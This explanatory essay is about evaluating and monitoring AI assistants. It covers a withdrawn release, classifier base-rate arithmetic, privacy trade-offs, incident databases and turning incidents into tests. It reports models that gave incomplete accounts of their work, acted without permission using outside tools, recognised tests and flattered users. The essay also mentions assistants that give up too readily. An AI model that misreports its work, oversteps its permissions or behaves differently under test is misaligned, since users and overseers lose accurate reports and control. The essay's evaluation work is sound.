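In an interview carried in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to act without permission, sometimes using outside tools or services when that might be unsafe.

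The model was also better at finishing difficult tasks without help, and Jain described a trade-off between the two. An assistant that asks permission at every step is safe but tiresome, while one that works around every obstacle will sometimes do things its user didn't want. Evaluators therefore need to score both faults, because a developer that tested only for overstepping could pass a model that gave up as soon as a website failed to load.

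In 2025, OpenAI had only an impression that something was wrong, and its figures supported release. In 2026, it had measured the fault and, the day before its annual developer conference, was willing to delay a launch because of it.

A comparison with the previous model is not enough, however. If a developer allows each release to be 5% worse than the last, the rate of bad behaviour after ten releases will be

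1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times the original rate. A fixed limit would catch this slow decline.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. In passages that thezvi quotes, the system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had similar results to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. An assistant with this fault might write a financial summary without mentioning that it could not open one of the accounts.

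This resembles the dishonesty that counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. The resemblance does not prove that OpenAI lowered its standard, because GPT-6.2 may have been much more honest than GPT-6.1 and only slightly less honest than GPT-6. Outsiders could settle this if OpenAI published all three models' scores and the limit. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising tests, so thezvi suspects that similar scores hide a decline, which is possible but cannot be confirmed from the scores alone.

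### Monitoring real use, step by step

Staff discovered the fault in GPT-4o through post-deployment monitoring, which means watching how people use a model after its release. To measure how often a problem occurs, and not just whether it does, a company has to sample conversations, classify them, protect users' privacy and correct the count for errors.

An evaluator must first decide whether to sample conversations or users. A random sample of conversations is right for estimating how many conversations go wrong, but a user who has 70 conversations a week is 70 times as likely to appear in it as someone who has one. To estimate how many people have a problem, the evaluator should choose users at random and examine each one's conversations over the same period.

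A model usually classifies the conversations using a written definition, much as model graders score test answers. The definition of distress, for example, has to distinguish a person in danger from a novelist describing a suicide or a nurse asking about overdoses. Clinicians can label some of the conversations so that the evaluator can measure how often the model is wrong.

The company can protect privacy by keeping the conversations themselves away from its analysts. Anthropic's Clio tool uses a model to summarise each conversation without personal details and group similar summaries. Analysts see only descriptions of groups that are large enough to hide any individual. Weidinger and colleagues regard Clio as a promising source of test material because it could help make test prompts resemble what people really ask.

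The count still needs correcting. If *p* is the true share of worrying conversations, *s* is the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags, then the share it flags is

*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is worrying, and the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The table shows the results for a million conversations.

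| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Worrying | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 |

The classifier flags almost 1.1% of conversations, about 11 times the true rate of worrying conversations, and only 8% of its flags are correct. If worrying conversations became twice as common, the number of flags would rise by only about 8%, so staff watching a chart of flags might overlook the change.

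Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

This works only if the evaluator knows *f* very precisely. With the correct value of 1%, the answer is 0.1%. If the evaluator believes *f* is 0.9%, the answer roughly doubles to 0.21%, and at 1.1% it falls below zero. To measure *f* to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to check about 38,000 harmless conversations.

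People can save time by reviewing a random sample of the flagged conversations and estimating what share are worrying. In the example, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 83 worrying conversations, which implies about 900 among all 10,890 flagged. But this method does not count the 100 worrying conversations that the classifier missed. They are spread among 989,110 unflagged conversations, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of the unflagged ones would probably find none.

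### What OpenAI and Anthropic have counted

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT's users showed signs of distress or reliance.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by then, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people and 0.15% was about 1.2 million. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement could greatly change such low figures. A classifier that wrongly flagged one user in 1,400 would produce an estimate of 0.07% even if nobody had the symptoms.

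The estimates also do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. Among hundreds of millions of people, many will be suicidal in any week, and some will mention it to an assistant.

Anthropic has counted conversations instead of users. In 2025, it reported that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were about emotional support, advice or companionship, and that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's estimates of attachment because they describe what people talked about, and a person can become attached to an assistant they use only for work.

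*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a later study by researchers mostly at Anthropic, looked for harmful influence in about 1.5 million Claude conversations. In roughly one in 1,300, a model found severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, for example by confirming a delusion. Severe potential to distort the user's actions was rarer, at about one in 6,000. These figures describe potential harm because the researchers could read what Claude wrote but usually could not see what the user went on to believe or do. Users tended to rate conversations with this potential more favourably than others, which is further evidence that approval is a poor measure of safety.

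### Measuring well-being without watching people

The most useful evidence about well-being is also the most private. To find out whether an assistant is making someone lonelier, an evaluator would want to link months of that person's conversations, ask about friends and family, and perhaps learn the person's age and medical history. A privacy rule that requires conversations to be deleted after a month, or separated from accounts, would make it impossible to link them this way.

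Methods that report only on groups cannot show whether one person is getting worse, and they can hide small groups. If a tool shows analysts only topics that at least 1,000 people have discussed, they will not see a harm that affects 300 speakers of a minority language.

Adding random noise to the counts has a similar cost. In differential privacy, a mathematical method of protecting individuals, the analyst adds enough noise that the published result barely depends on whether any one person is in the data. If each person adds at most one to a count, a common version of the method adds an average error of

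1 ÷ ε

people, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, the count is typically off by about ten. This hardly matters for a group with 5,000 cases, but a count of eight becomes useless.

A company could instead invite users to join a panel, link their conversations to regular questionnaires, and let them leave and delete their data at any time. People could then decide how much to reveal. But those who are ashamed of their dependence, or who don't recognise it, may be the least likely to join, so the panel would probably underestimate the problem.

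Anonymity also prevents a company from contacting a user in danger, because it cannot connect the worrying conversation to an account. But if the company can make that connection, a government or a hacker might be able to as well. The assistant can avoid part of this conflict by offering a helpline within the conversation, which doesn't require an employee to read it. Companies can also give researchers only anonymous data and leave emergencies to a small, separate team with strict rules on access.

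### Incident reports and the medical model

A company monitors for problems it has already defined, whereas an incident report can describe one that nobody expected. Medicine has long used such reports to find side effects that were too rare for trials to detect or that affected patients the trials left out. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send the reports to a central database, and the law requires some of these people and companies to do so.

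Reports of heart inflammation (myocarditis) after COVID-19 vaccination are an example. Oster and colleagues (2022), cited by Weidinger and colleagues, examined 1,991 reports received by the US database by August 2021 and confirmed 1,626 as myocarditis. They then compared the number of cases with the number of doses given and the illness's normal rate. Among boys aged 16 and 17, they found about 106 cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine, far more than they would have expected by chance. Because the findings were this precise, health authorities could target their new advice instead of stopping vaccination for everyone.

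AI incident databases are much less complete.

| System | How incidents enter it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US vaccine database | Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects | Many cases go unreported, and a report does not prove the cause |
| AI Incident Database | People submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors review them | Harms that no journalist has covered rarely appear |
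| AI incident monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | Software finds and sorts news stories | It also depends on the news, and the software can misread a story |
| Companies' own disclosures | Staff or monitoring systems find an incident, and the company decides what to publish | The company can leave out incidents |

The news is a poor source for gradual harms, because reporters are more likely to cover an assistant that deletes a company's files than a student who slowly stops seeing friends. Companies can learn about more incidents, especially those that stay inside the company. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. Staff can use such a process to raise a problem early, but outsiders benefit only if the company discloses the problem publicly or has to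 report it to a regulator.

AI databases also lack user counts, the equivalent of the number of doses. Twelve reports about an assistant with a million users imply a higher rate than 100 reports about one with 100 million, but companies seldom publish how many people use each version for each purpose. Evaluators also can't tell how many cases would have happened anyway. If 10 million adults use an assistant and one adult in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year, about 2,000 users will have one that year even if the assistant plays no part, and some of their families may blame it.

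A useful report would therefore include the date, the product and its version, the conversation if the user agrees to share it, and what happened to the person afterwards. The version matters because the company may replace it within weeks. Someone who tried to reproduce the GPT-4o fault in May 2025 would have been testing a different model.

### Turning an incident into a test

Suppose a user writes that they have stopped taking a prescribed medicine and feel wonderful, and the assistant congratulates them. An engineer should first save the conversation and the exact version of the assistant, then rerun the conversation many times. If the assistant makes this mistake in 3% of attempts, an engineer who tries ten times has a 74% chance of missing it. With 100 attempts, the chance falls to about 5%.

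The engineer then varies the details, such as the medicine, the user's age and the language, to find what sets off the mistake. These variations, together with a rule for what counts as a failure, become the test. To check the test, the engineer runs it on the old version of the assistant, which should fail, and on the corrected one, which should pass. The test also needs cases in which the user's doctor recommended stopping the medicine, so that a developer can't pass it by making the assistant argue with every patient.

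As with other tests meant to give assurance, someone other than the engineers should keep part of this one secret.

OpenAI has added tests in response to incidents several times. It added tests of sycophancy after the GPT-4o update. Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that the company also drew on the attack on Hugging Face for the launch test of a model that searches for security weaknesses. OpenAI also trained that model to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised.

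Ordinary use can also provide material for evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the model's hallucinations in cases that users had flagged. It also covers a simulation, based on how OpenAI's staff use Codex, that the company used to forecast misbehaviour.

An incident can also change the conditions for training, and a fault found in one model can delay the training of the next long before there is a finished product to test. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring, and held back a larger run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should not continue the reinforcement learning of any leading model without structured safety documents. Its guidelines for these documents include how to investigate incidents.

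Tests built from complaints cover only faults that somebody noticed and disliked. People who enjoy an assistant's flattery give it a thumbs-up, so a developer that collected only thumbs-down cases would have little material for testing sycophancy. The developer also needs to examine a random sample of the conversations that users liked.
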